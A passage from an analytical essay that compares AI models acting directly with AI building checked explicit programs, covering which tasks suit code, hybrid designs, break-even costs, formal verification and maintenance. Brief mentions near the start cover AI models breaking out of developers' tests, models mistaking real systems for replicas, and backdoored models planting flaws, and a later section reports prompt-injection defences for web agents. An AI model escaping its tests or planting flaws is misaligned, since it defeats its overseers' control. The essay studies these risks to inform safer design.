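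Confinement also makes the builder less useful. Philipp discovered the swapped fields in his SSH program only by connecting it to OpenSSH. A confined builder would need a copy of OpenSSH to run the same test. StrongDM's replicas of outside services show that such copies can work. However, a builder that usually works with replicas may mistake a real system for a replica, as some of the Claude models did.

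The third reply is that fewer places need guarding. If thousands of offices have AI act directly, each has an agent with access to its money all year round. Under the strategy, a few workshops could build programs for all of them and switch off the AI that writes the programs between jobs. Guarding even one developer's agents is a large task. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, and its wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which Claude reviewed more closely.

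But this advantage depends on having AI write software in only a few places, and coding agents now work almost everywhere. Concentration also carries a risk, because a flaw planted through a corrupted model, which de Moura warns about, would reach every customer of a central software supplier. The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic also began in the developers' own tests, which are among the few settings that any version of the strategy would have to guard.

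How much an organisation gains from a builder AI therefore depends partly on how aligned and reliable the AI is, as Ammann acknowledges for ARIA's programme. The programme is watching whether alignment methods keep working as models become much more capable or as new kinds of AI appear. An office that can trust its builder can let it download libraries, question staff and test the program against the bank's systems. Otherwise, the office has to do those jobs itself and write a tighter specification, so the AI saves less labour.

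## Which tasks can be turned into explicit programs

The invoice office already had a written policy, so the builder AI only had to turn rules into code. Many skills don't start out as rules. People can't list the steps they use to recognise a friend's face, and a network that recognises faces doesn't provide a list of steps either. The strategy can replace direct action only where an explicit program does the task well enough, and nobody knows yet how many tasks that covers.

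### How much can a network write down?

Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as code. His only support is a comparison between cats, which can't code at all, and people, who can write a modest fraction of what they know in a language such as Python. He expects a system close to superintelligence to be very good at this.

Even if the conjecture is true, it may help less than it seems to. Suppose one network has learned 100 things and can write down 30 of them, and a later network has learned 1,000 and can write down 600. The share has doubled, but the number of things the network can't write down has grown from 70 to 400. A company that compares the later network with the best program that network can write may find a wider gap than before.

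The constructability proposal leaves open whether plain code can match neural networks on abilities as general as a person's. It notes that people have never solved Go or ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, without deep learning. But human programmers are slow, and AI could write far more code. By the proposal's estimate, someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, about the size of Apple's macOS. So the program need not be impossibly long if ten lines are enough for each concept, though this is in doubt for concepts such as what a cat looks like.

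In their own experiment, a flower recogniser built from separate parts made three times as many errors as an ordinary small neural network, even though its parts were still neural networks and not plain code. They trained one tiny network to recognise petals and another to recognise the disk at a flower's centre, and combined the two into a detector of flower heads that was right 85% of the time. The full recogniser scored 76% and the ordinary network 92% on a set of pictures in which half showed the chosen kind of flower, so guessing would score 50%. (A reader's comment quotes 79% for the full recogniser, apparently from an earlier version of their text.) This was a small trial in 2024, when AI was much worse at coding, so it doesn't settle the question.

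In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested what current models can write down by asking three frontier models to build a system that answers multiple-choice school science questions, without training anything. Each model got ten example questions and a place to run code. When free to choose the design, all three wrote short facts and compiled them into a table that a fixed procedure searches. One fact was that hollow bones make birds light enough to fly, and the system used it to answer a question about which adaptation helps a bird fly.

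The tables were very easy to audit. Deleting one line from a table written by Claude Opus 5.5 changed, on average, fewer than two of 3,530 answers. But the best table answered only 54.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. A small language model fine-tuned on such questions got 82.1%. On MMLU, an exam that covers many more subjects, the tables did no better than guessing.

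Opus 5.5 almost certainly knows more science than that small model, so in these runs it could write down much less knowledge than it can use. The tables can only be used to look up facts, not to combine several in a chain of reasoning. The experiment didn't compare older models with newer ones, so it doesn't test whether the exportable share is growing.

### Finding a program by trial and error

If a computer can score each attempt, a builder AI can find a program by trial and error instead of writing what it already knows as code. It writes many programs, sees which ones work and improves on those. Google's AlphaEvolve searches for scheduling rules this way.

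*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena et al., 2025) applies the method to caches with a system called PolicySmith. A cache keeps copies of data in fast storage, and when it fills up, a rule decides which item to discard. PolicySmith had GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, write 25 candidate rules per round for 20 rounds, or 500 in total. It ran each rule on a recording of real storage requests and showed the model the two best as examples for the next round. One of the winning rules is about 20 lines long. It gives an item 20 points for each use and subtracts points if the item is large or has gone unused for a while.

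Dwivedula and colleagues repeated the search for eight recordings, for about $7 in total model fees. Each winning rule matched or beat 14 established rules on its own recording. That test is biased in the AI's favor, because the search had picked each rule for its score on the same data. Across a set of 105 recordings, one of the rules beat all 14 competitors on 48% of them. On average, though, the best AI-written rules came second to GDSF, a rule from 1998. The researchers want a separate rule for each setting, so coming second on average doesn't defeat their purpose, but someone has to notice when a setting has changed enough to need a new rule.

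The researchers also had AI write rules for congestion control, which sets how fast a computer sends data so that it doesn't overload the network. These rules run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which has a checker that rejects unsafe code. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed the checker on the first try and 19 more passed after the model received the error messages. On an emulated connection, the accepted rules used between 23% and 98% of the capacity. They did not compare these rules with existing ones, so the trial only shows that AI can write code that passes the kernel's checker.

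Unlike the work above, several studies from 2026 compare explicit code with a neural network, usually one trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights by trial and error to earn a higher reward. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026), agents wrote programs that steer simulated flows of air and liquid, and the agents and the networks got the same amount of simulation. In *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o evolved a program to land a simulated spacecraft. In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), OpenAI's Codex worked without human help to write programs that play 57 Atari games. *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) covers scheduling, routing and max-cut, the problem of splitting a graph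 in two so that the links between the halves have the greatest total weight.

| Task | Study | AI-written program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow control, 13 tasks | Garnier and colleagues | Better on 8, equal on 2 | Better on 3 |
| Spacecraft landing | Guo and colleagues | 70% success, mean reward 144 | 60% success, mean reward 214 |
| Atari games, median score (human level = 1) | Weng | 0.83 | 0.80 and 0.98 for two versions of a standard method |
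| Scheduling 20 jobs on 20 machines (lower is better) | Chen and colleagues | 1,812 | 1,971 |
| Max-cut on 200-point graphs (higher is better) | Chen and colleagues | 189.4 | 184.3 |
| Touring 50 cities (lower is better) | Chen and colleagues | 6.50 | 5.74 |
| Delivering to 50 customers (lower is better) | Chen and colleagues | 9.65 | 8.18 |

The flow-control results are the most impressive. In a simulated turbulent channel, the program cut drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the best network. An engineer can also see how the programs work. One of them controls waves in a thin falling film of liquid, using sensors upstream of its jets. After detecting a wave, it waits 11 time steps to give the wave time to reach the jet. When the researchers went from five jets to ten, the agent kept the same design and changed a few constants, including the delay, which it shortened to 8 steps.

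More data did not help, however. On a task with air flowing past a cylinder, Garnier and colleagues offered the agent measurements from the entire flow, and its best score fell from −0.12 to −0.33. A network using the ordinary sensors scored about zero. The agent tried many of the new measurements but found none useful enough to keep.

The 70% landing result is weaker than it looks because it comes from the best program found in a long search and has no margin of error. Five shorter searches with the same method averaged 40%. The program's lower mean reward also suggests that it does worse than the network when it fails.

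Results on individual Atari games varied widely around the median. Codex reached the maximum score in Breakout, where a program can predict where the ball will land. The networks scored far higher in other games, including Atlantis and Video Pinball. In Montezuma's Revenge, a long exploration game, the best program replayed a fixed sequence of 86 moves, so it had no way to recover if the game went differently.

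Chen and colleagues came closest to testing whether a trained network's skill can be moved into code. During the search, they compared each program's choices with the network's in the same situations and showed the disagreements to the AI that wrote the programs. In scheduling, the resulting programs outperformed the network. In the 50-city tours, the feedback shortened the average tour from 6.61 to 6.50, which closed only about 13% of the gap to the network's average of 5.74.

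Planning a tour of cities doesn't require a neural network. LKH, a conventional solver written by people, found tours of length 5.71, slightly shorter than the network's, though it took about ten times as long. The AI-written programs were simple rules that choose one city at a time, and each search tried only 100 of them. A builder AI could use LKH itself or write a program more like it.

In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) used a search algorithm instead of a language model to find short factory-scheduling programs that switch between five standard rules. On the largest problems, the programs' schedules were about 1% longer than the best known, compared with 7% for a neural network choosing among the same rules. On the smallest problems, the programs' schedules were 9.1% longer than the best known and the best neural method's were 6.5% longer, but a conventional solver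 given an hour came within 0.02%. An organisation should therefore check whether a good explicit program already exists before asking an AI for a new one.

The networks in all these comparisons were each built for a single task. No general model steered the air or chose the next city, so the studies do not compare explicit programs with direct action. Direct action is hardly practical for some of the tasks, because a general model would be too slow and expensive to consult for every packet or puff of air. The studies also relied on simulators that could score thousands of attempts, which many real tasks lack.

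### What makes a task suitable

A task suits an explicit program if its rules are stable, its success is measurable, its inputs are structured, and surprises are rare. The ratings in the table are rough judgements of how well some example tasks meet these conditions.

| Task | Stable rules | Measurable success | Structured inputs | Few surprises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving electronic invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
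| Choosing what a cache discards | Partly, as usage shifts | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Controlling a steel mill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within the usual range of jobs |
| Detecting fraud | No, as fraudsters adapt | Partly, as some fraud stays hidden | Mostly | No |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Talking freely with customers | Partly | Hardly | No | No |
| Diagnosing a new kind of fault | No | Yes | Partly | No |

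AI has made rules that change often less of a problem. Weng describes how programmers used to add a rule to fix one case, break another, add an exception, and end up with code that nobody dared to change. A coding agent can keep revising such a program, rerun old cases as tests, and simplify the code when it gets tangled. Weng thinks many rule-based systems failed because they cost too much to maintain, rather than because rules were too weak. But under the strategy, someone has to check every revision before it goes into use, which is easy if an invoice policy changes twice a year and much harder if fraudsters change their methods every week.

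Success has to be measurable because the builder AI needs either a specification to meet or a score to improve. For a cache, an obvious score is the share of requests it fails to serve. A letter of condolence has no obvious score, because even if people rate such letters, a program that earns high ratings may just be using phrases that raters like.

Even a program whose inputs are only numbers can fail in conditions it wasn't designed for. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had an AI write programs for a simulated mill that rolls hot steel thinner in several passes. They proved three safety properties for all 174 programs they audited, including that the program never rolls the steel thinner than the target. The best program scored 31 to 35% higher than a deliberately simple hand-written one. They then tested both on 42 jobs outside the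 conditions the AI had worked with. The AI's program got stuck on five, while the simple one finished 40.

One failure was caused by a rounding error. The steel was 5.400015 mm thick and the target was 2 mm, so it still had to be reduced by 3.400015 mm. The mill could reduce it by at most 3.4 mm in one pass. The program had a rule for finishing the job when the remaining reduction was within that limit, but it was over by 0.000015 mm. The program then followed a different rule and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm, which the mill ignored because it skips any reduction below 1 mm. The thickness hadn't changed, so the program repeated the request until time ran out.

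Like the invoice program that refuses everything, this one never did anything forbidden. A requirement to make progress would have exposed the fault, but the specification didn't include one. A human operator would have noticed that the steel was no longer getting thinner, and a general model running the mill might have too, which is an advantage of direct action. Siboni and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping four programs and using simulation to choose the best one for each job. That left at most one failure in the 42 jobs, but the method works only where a good simulator exists.

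Perception is hard to turn into explicit programs because nobody can say in code what a raw image has to contain, and a single pixel has no meaning that the AI could use in a rule. Ok and Lee had Opus 5.5 write the weights of small networks by hand to sort photographs into ten classes. The networks got 21 to 28% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of the Atari programs did work from screen images, but in a game like Breakout the ball and paddle have fixed colours, which makes them much easier to find than a cat in a photograph.

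Open conversation has unstructured inputs and no clear score. When Ok and Lee removed the multiple-choice options and asked for answers in words, Opus 5.5's system scored 19 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. Returning the stored answer to the most similar practice question scored 17. An explicit program can run a telephone menu or fill in a form letter, which is enough for some organisations, but it can't yet deal with a customer who describes an unusual problem in their own words.

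Nobody can write rules in advance for a novel situation, such as the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, whose cause was unknown until Claude found it. A program can still detect that a case falls outside its limits and pass it to a person, as the invoice program might do with any invoice in a foreign currency. The program then handles the common cases safely, and the office has to deal with the rest another way. A clerk can manage them if they make up 2% of invoices, but if they make up half, the office will be tempted to give them to a general model.

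### Small networks inside checked code

Many tasks are only partly suited to explicit code. A hybrid system uses a small neural network for the rest and leaves the decisions to checked code.

Before 2020, the chess engine Stockfish was an explicit program that played far better than any human. It searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions with hand-written rules. According to the constructability proposal, it gained more than 700 rating points while the length of its code hardly changed. A player rated 700 points higher than an opponent should score about 98% against them. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to score positions, and said the new version would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against the previous one.

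Explicit code was therefore enough to play superhuman chess, but not to beat the best engines. Engine developers compete in tournaments, so they had a strong reason to adopt the network. Developers have less reason to use one when a program only has to be good enough, as in the invoice office. In a hybrid like Stockfish, ordinary code still generates the moves, so a bad score from the network can lose the game but can't make the engine play an illegal move.

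The invoice office would need a hybrid if some suppliers sent paper invoices. A small network could read each scan and output the supplier, order number, amount and bank account. The approval program would then treat these like the fields of an electronic invoice. If someone wrote a note to the program on the invoice, it would still have no effect, because the network can only fill in those fields.

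The proof about the approval program still holds, but it covers the amount the network read, which may differ from the amount on the invoice. Suppose £10,000 remains on an order and the network reads £1,600 as £6,100. The program pays £6,100. The total paid stays within the order's value, as the proof guarantees, but the office has overpaid by £4,500. The code can catch many such errors by checking that the items on the invoice add up to the total and sending the scan to a clerk if they don't.

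An auditor can read the code and confirm that the network can't do anything except fill in the fields. The auditor can't read the rule by which the network tells a 1 from a 7, and has to test it on samples instead. If the network misreads 1% of scans, the chance that 300 random scans show no errors is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

If the network misreads none of 300 randomly sampled scans, that is fairly good evidence that its error rate is below 1%. But a 1% error rate could mean 100 misreadings a year in an office that handles 10,000 invoices. The evidence also applies only to scans like those in the sample. A dishonest supplier could design an invoice that the network misreads, and random testing would be unlikely to reveal this weakness.

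How much of a hybrid people can audit depends on whether the network or the code handles the difficult part of the task. In the invoice office, the network only reads, and the code makes the decision. Ok and Lee describe the opposite case. They had Opus 5.5 write a readable table for classifying photographs, but this time a large pretrained network first converted each picture into meaningful codes. Accuracy rose to 96.1%. They attribute this to the pretrained network, since a conventionally trained classifier did about as well on the same codes with only 100 labelled pictures. An auditor could read the whole table and still not know why the system mistook a particular dog for a cat.

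Weng can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python, and proposes a hybrid for robots in which small networks would recognise objects and estimate their positions, while code would set the safety limits and handle recovery from mistakes. The safety limits are then only as reliable as those estimates. A robot whose code forbids it to come within a metre of a person could still hit someone its network fails to detect. The Little Bird's monitor similarly depended on data about the helicopter's position.

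## What it costs to build a program once or call a model every time

When an explicit program can do a task, an organisation must still pay to build and check it before it handles its first case. Having a model do the task directly costs little to start, but the organisation pays for model calls on every case. The program is therefore cheaper only above a certain number of cases, called the break-even volume.

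### Deriving the break-even volume

Let *B* be the cost of building and checking the program, *m* the model's cost per case under direct action, and *p* the cost of running the program on one case. Some cases will fall outside the program's rules, so let *e* be the share that it sends back to a model. Direct action on *N* cases costs *Nm*. The program costs

*B* + *Np* + *eNm*,

because it looks at every case and the model then handles a share *e* of them. The two costs are equal when

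*N* = *B* / ((1 − *e*)*m* − *p*).

The denominator is the saving per case. If it is zero or negative, the program never pays for itself, however many cases it handles.

The best-documented figures for these quantities come from an experiment with short business programs. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a person describe a workflow in a structured file, and Claude Opus 4.5 used the file to write a function of 20 to 50 lines. Their system put the function into a tested template that already handled jobs such as database access. The result then had to pass a security scan, syntax and type checks, a trial run, and a comparison with known correct answers. If it failed, the AI tried again with the error messages. The researchers did not attempt formal proofs.

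The researchers tested this on 400 tasks that required turning a plain-English request into the right function call. Providers charge for models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Generating the program took 9,600 tokens, after which it ran without a model. Asking the model directly took 552 tokens per case, so the program used fewer tokens in total after about 17 cases (9,600 / 552 ≈ 17.4). For a million cases a month, they calculate a total cost of $555 with the program and $22,000 with the model, including $500 for servers in both. The program typically answered in 4.5 milliseconds, compared with two seconds for the model.

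The figure of 17 leaves out most of what an auditor would care about, including the time people spend describing the workflow, collecting right answers and reading the code. By comparison, 9,600 tokens cost less than a dollar at the study's prices. The code may also take longer to read than a person's would, since its average score on a standard measure of branching was 23.8, compared with 8 for human code. The AI failed to produce an accurate program for 16 of the 400 tasks, though the final check caught all 16 before deployment.

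### The invoice office's figures

Dividing the monthly costs by a million gives *m* = $0.022 and *p* of about $0.00056. Suppose the invoice office spends $5,000 on building and checking its program, and the program sends 5% of invoices back to a model. Then

*N* = 5,000 / (0.95 × 0.022 − 0.00056) ≈ 246,000 invoices.

The $5,000 and the 5% are assumptions. The other two inputs come from the function-calling task, which may need much less text than an invoice does. The answer is very sensitive to some of these inputs.

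| Assumptions | Model cost per case | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.022 | 246,000 |
| Half of all invoices go back to a model | $0.022 | 479,000 |
| Model prices are a third as high | $0.0073 | 780,000 |
| Model prices are a tenth as high | $0.0022 | 3.3 million |
| Model prices are a tenth as high, and the program costs $500 | $0.0022 | 326,000 |
| The model uses 10,000 tokens per invoice | $0.39 | 13,500 |

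The third row may be more accurate than the first. Trooskens and colleagues assume that Opus 4.5 costs $15 per million input tokens, but *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of AI on proofs about Rust systems, lists the price as $5.

But a model that looks up the supplier, the order, the delivery and past payments could easily use far more than 552 tokens. That would make direct action more expensive and the program more attractive, as in the last row.

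An office with 10,000 invoices a year would take about 25 years to reach the break-even point of 246,000. It would spend only $220 a year on the model, so a program could save it little. To recover its money within a year, it would have to get the program built and checked for about $200, which buys about one hour of a senior programmer's time at the rate Milnes uses ($375,000 a year including overheads). A company with a million invoices a month would break even in about a week. Small offices could share a program, but someone would have to check that it fits each office's policy.

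Trooskens and colleagues say that model prices have fallen roughly tenfold a year, but they still expect organisations to favour programs because use is growing even faster than prices are falling. More use pushes more tasks past their break-even volume, although cheaper models also raise that volume unless checking becomes cheaper too. If *B* and *m* both fall tenfold, the break-even volume is 326,000, not much higher than at the start. The case for programs therefore depends heavily on how much human work remains in building and checking them.

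This comparison assumes that the program and the model make mistakes equally often and that their mistakes are equally costly. Suppose instead that the model mishandles one more invoice in a thousand than the program does, and that each mistake costs $50. Those extra mistakes add an average of 5 cents per invoice to the cost of direct action, more than double the cost of the model calls. The break-even volume drops from 246,000 to about 74,000 invoices. An office that knows its error rates can therefore make a better decision than one that compares only token bills.

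### Programs that still call a model

Paper invoices are harder. In the same study, Trooskens and colleagues used 5,680 invoices with badly recognised text and layouts from hundreds of suppliers. A program that relied on text-matching rules found only 20.3% of the key fields, such as the invoice number and the total.

They then kept the workflow in code but had it call the model to extract the fields, with the instructions and output format fixed in advance. This version got 80.0% of the key fields right, the same as the model alone, and 80.4% of the line items, compared with 74.5% for the model alone. Its median time was 2.7 seconds, compared with 6.3 for the model alone, but about a tenth of the documents needed retries, which raised its mean time to more than 10 seconds.

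The study gives no cost for the remaining model calls, which are part of *p*, but a similar design gives some idea. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Alibaba in which code written or approved by experts determines every step and calls a model only for bounded jobs, such as interpreting an error log. In internal measurements, focusing each call on one job cut token use by up to 66.7%. If the invoice office's remaining calls cost a third as much as direct action, its break-even volume rises from 246,000 to about 384,000. If they cost as much as direct action, the program can never be cheaper, though the office might still want it because an auditor can read how it decides.

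An office also couldn't pay suppliers using fields that are right 80% of the time. It would need to cross-check the totals, and would then send more invoices to a clerk or back to a model.

### Building only what has already worked

An organisation that waits to see which cases recur can avoid paying for programs it will hardly use. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that does this for faults in cloud networks and handles tens of thousands of incidents a month.

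A new kind of incident goes to an AI agent. The agent may look at anything within its assigned scope but needs a person's approval to change anything. If it succeeds, the system turns the record of its actions into a reusable procedure. After at least ten successful runs without a safety violation, with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of them, the system can hard-code most steps and keep the model only for interpretation. After 50 more successful runs and a person's review of the logic, it can remove the model entirely.

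Over eight months, the share of incidents handled without a model rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% used the hybrid form, and agents handled the remaining 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending on the agents must have fallen by at least about 40%.

Malik's token figures suggest where the remaining money goes. An agent run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens and a hybrid run 1,000 to 5,000. Taking the middle of each range, the average incident after eight months would use

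0.25 × 30,000 + 0.30 × 3,000 = 8,400 tokens,

which is 72% less than 30,000 and agrees well with the reported saving. Nearly 90% of those 8,400 tokens come from the quarter of incidents that agents still handle. Converting more of the hybrid procedures to pure code would therefore save very little.

This is the strongest evidence here that organisations can save money by moving real work from direct action to explicit programs. But it comes from one company, and from an engineer reporting on what he describes as his own deployment. Malik acknowledges that it is not a controlled comparison. Cheaper models or better prompts over those eight months could account for part of the saving.

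The method also requires a period in which an agent acts directly. People approve its changes during that period, which limits the danger, but an organisation that wanted to keep agents away from its systems altogether could not use the method.

The AI's share of the cost of building a program can be recovered after far fewer uses than Malik's thresholds suggest. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, gave agents 87 tasks with written instructions. After one run, a second AI turned the record of that run into a mix of programs and steps that needed judgement. On repeated requests, this cut token use by 81% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% with Claude Opus 4.8, while success rates stayed about the same. Across all the tasks, the savings covered the cost of writing the programs after 1.1 reuses with Sonnet and 1.5 with Opus.

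Writing the programs before any run was less successful because the AI had to guess details that only a run would reveal, and some of its guesses were wrong. On 58 of 84 tasks, writing a program and using it once took more tokens than ordinary direct action.

Nobody reviewed these programs, and a model still started each one and supplied its inputs. The automatic check replayed each program on the original request, so a program could pass with that request's values written into its code. Three of Sonnet's programs did this and gave wrong answers when the researchers changed the request. Human review or a better test could have caught the mistake, but either would have added to the cost of building, which averaged about 77 cents per task with Sonnet.

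### The price of a proof

Formal verification adds to *B*, and for most of its history it added so much that few organisations considered it. According to Kleppmann, this was because the bugs in most systems cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. He adds that the losses from bugs often fall on users rather than the developer.

The usual example is seL4, whose proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, puts the whole project at 25 person-years, including the design, the code and much new research, and thinks it could repeat the work in under ten. The group compares this with conventional high-level security certification, which by a rule of thumb cost $1,000 per line, or about $8.7 million for a system of that size, and would have given less assurance.

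microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post by a member of the seL4 project, puts the cost of seL4's design, code and proof at less than $400 a line, excluding one-off spending on tools. A comparable kernel without a proof had cost a third to a half as much. So even before AI, proof was affordable for small, critical software, though far too expensive for an invoice office.

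AI has lowered the cost of verified code. Using the same salary for both, Milnes calculates a cost of about $844 per line of executable code for the seL4 operating system kernel and about $4.30 for his own verified textbook algorithms. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's savings, because a kernel is harder to verify than textbook algorithms. Philipp also estimates that supervising an agent took 20 to 40 times less time than manual work.

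A closer match is xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had Claude write proofs about xv6's 6,657 lines of code. The proofs cover the compiled program running on a detailed model of the processor, including interrupts and power failures, but they don't show that the system will always make progress. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs. If both researchers worked on it full time, that is about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4.

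They spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus the rent of several cloud computers. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) points out that subscriptions are heavily discounted compared with paying per token, so this figure understates what the AI work was worth. At Opus 4.5's price of $5 per million, the roughly 2.5 billion uncached input tokens alone would have cost about $12,500.

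The researchers' own time was the larger cost. They typed 6,058 prompts, and several times they let an agent work for days on a badly posed problem before discarding the result and starting again. Milnes's accounts show the same pattern. AI made up only about 2% of the $312,317 total cost of his two versions of the textbook.

For small programs, the AI's part now costs very little. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues reported a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. *SpecAgent* (2026), a system that writes specifications for existing C programs and tries to verify them, cost 62 cents and took 28 minutes per program. Hard problems can still cost much more. In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, one attempt by Opus 4.5 cost more than $500 and ended without a proof. An organisation should therefore set a spending limit for each attempt.

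Suppose the invoice program has 200 lines. At $400 a line it would cost $80,000, and the office would have to process about 3.9 million invoices to recover that. At Milnes's rate it would cost $860, which the office would recover after about 42,000 invoices. The $860 estimate is probably too low for a single small program, because someone has to learn the office's policy however short the code is.

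Kleppmann's comparison can justify a proof even when the savings on model calls don't. If an unproved program has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would lose the office $100,000, the expected loss is $2,000, so removing that risk is worth $860 but not $80,000. But the proof removes only faults that the specification rules out. If half the risk comes from wrong delivery records, which the proof doesn't address, the proof is worth at most $1,000. And if the loss would fall on the office's suppliers, the office may not count it.

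### When the rules change

A program also has to be kept up to date. The LessWrong essay *please measure verification burden* distinguishes proofs that an organisation pays for once from those it has to keep paying for. It warns that safety plans go wrong when they assume proof is cheap everywhere or rule it out as impossibly expensive.

The xv6 project provides some of the first measurements of this ongoing effort. Any change to the source code moved addresses in the compiled program and broke proofs that mentioned them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proofs to a new version of the code 26 times. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours and also required a change to the specification, because the code had gained a new check. Together, the measured updates took 1.8% of the agents' time on the project.

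Mechanical changes therefore took little effort, but the researchers found that changing an existing specification was the slowest part of the work. Strengthening one system call's guarantee could mean revising many files that relied on it. An invoice program is far smaller, but policy changes do alter its specification.

If the office changes its policy *r* times a year and each change costs *C*, the program saves money only if the yearly number of invoices is more than

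*rC* / ((1 − *e*)*m* − *p*).

With two changes a year at $500 each, the office would need to process about 49,000 invoices a year to cover the changes, before recovering any of the original $5,000. Under direct action, someone would only have to edit a sentence in the model's instructions. A careful office would still retest the model after each edit and whenever the provider replaced it with a newer one, so direct action has maintenance costs too.

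Programs that use other people's websites face unannounced changes to those sites. In *Agentic Compilation*, Chundru (2026) had models write a list of browser actions, which a simple engine then carried out without a model. For his main example, collecting five facts from each of 500 web pages, he estimates that an agent that rereads the page at every step would cost $150, or $15 if it reused most of what it had read. Writing the list once costs less than 10 cents.

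The models produced a usable list in 46 of 50 attempts at data collection, 47 of 50 at identifying a site's technology, and 8 of 10 at filling in forms. A person reviewed each list before it ran and could fix mistakes by hand. Chundru doesn't include that person's time in the cost, which matters because the dollar amounts are so small. At Milnes's hourly rate, $15 pays for about four minutes of review.

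When a website changes and a button is no longer where the list places it, the engine stops. Stopping is safer than guessing, since an agent that misreads a new page may submit the wrong form. Chundru's design then uses a model to find the new button without changing the rest of the list. He argues that major redesigns happen only once or twice a year, but he offers no data and says longer studies are needed. A company that used 50 websites, each changing twice a year, would need about two repairs a week.

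Malik's system failed in a similar way when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and a program could no longer read it. The system automatically went back to the hybrid form so that a model could interpret the new format, then removed the model after a series of successful runs. This kept the service running cheaply, but it also brought a model back when something unexpected had happened, without a person deciding that it should. This is still much safer than handing the incident to an agent, because the model could only interpret the output, not choose actions freely.

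### Rare cases

Some cases are too rare to justify a program at any plausible price. Suppose 5% of an office's 10,000 yearly invoices are unusual, in 200 different ways, so that each kind turns up two or three times a year. Even if a rule for one kind cost only $50, it would save about 5 cents a year in model calls at the original prices, or about $1 if the model used 10,000 tokens per invoice. Under Malik's thresholds, it would take at least five years to collect the 60 successful runs for an incident that happens once a month.

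The break-even formula sends such cases to a model, which means direct action on the very cases that are hardest to foresee. The safer choice is to send them to a clerk, but this changes the calculation. If a clerk costs *c* per case, then

*N* = *B* / (*m* − *ec* − *p*).

Suppose *c* is $5. If 5% of invoices go to the clerk, the clerk's time costs an average of 25 cents per invoice, more than ten times the 2.2 cents it would cost to have a model do the whole job. The program can then never be cheaper than direct action. To be cheaper, it would have to send the clerk fewer than about one invoice in 230. If the model uses 10,000 tokens per invoice, the program can still become cheaper overall after about 36,000 invoices.

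This assumes the model would handle the unusual invoices acceptably without a clerk, which an office has reason to doubt. But a manager looking only at the bill will see the clerk costs more than everything else combined, and may well let the model take over the exceptions. Adding rules for the most common exceptions helps, because each case a rule handles saves $5 in clerk time instead of a few cents in model calls, so a $50 rule pays for itself after ten cases.

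Writing a program for a task that will never recur needs a justification other than saving time or money. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI wrote a new program for every web task before it saw any content from the live site, so that instructions hidden in a page could not add actions. This took an average of 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for an agent that used the same kind of website functions but decided what to do as it went along. The programs completed 77.8% of tasks and the agent completed 66.7%. In a separate security test, no attacks succeeded against the programs, while 16.2% succeeded against the agent. The researchers also had to prepare a catalogue of each website's functions by hand, which is worthwhile only if many different tasks use the same site.

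## Why developers are drawn to AI that acts, and what could offset it

A company may have an AI act directly even when a program would cost less per case, because an agent may be quicker to set up, able to do more, or easier to sell. In the well-known essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues that most companies will choose agents. Gwern wrote it to argue against the idea that tool AI would be both safe and good enough.

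In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could nearly always build AI that displays an answer instead of acting on it. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. Gwern replies that developers won't want to stop at displaying the answer, because agents don't have to wait for slow humans and because AI that can act also learns better.

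### Removing the slow human

Suppose a person's part makes up a share *h* of the time it takes to reach a decision. Even if the machine's part took no time at all, the whole process could speed up by a factor of at most

1 / *h*.

This is a case of Amdahl's law. Gwern applies it to high-frequency trading, where firms compete to buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay, speeding up the machine can never make the firm more than twice as fast, and its rivals will beat it. As the machine gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so the gain from removing the person keeps growing.

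The person may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from chess engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose from the engine's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

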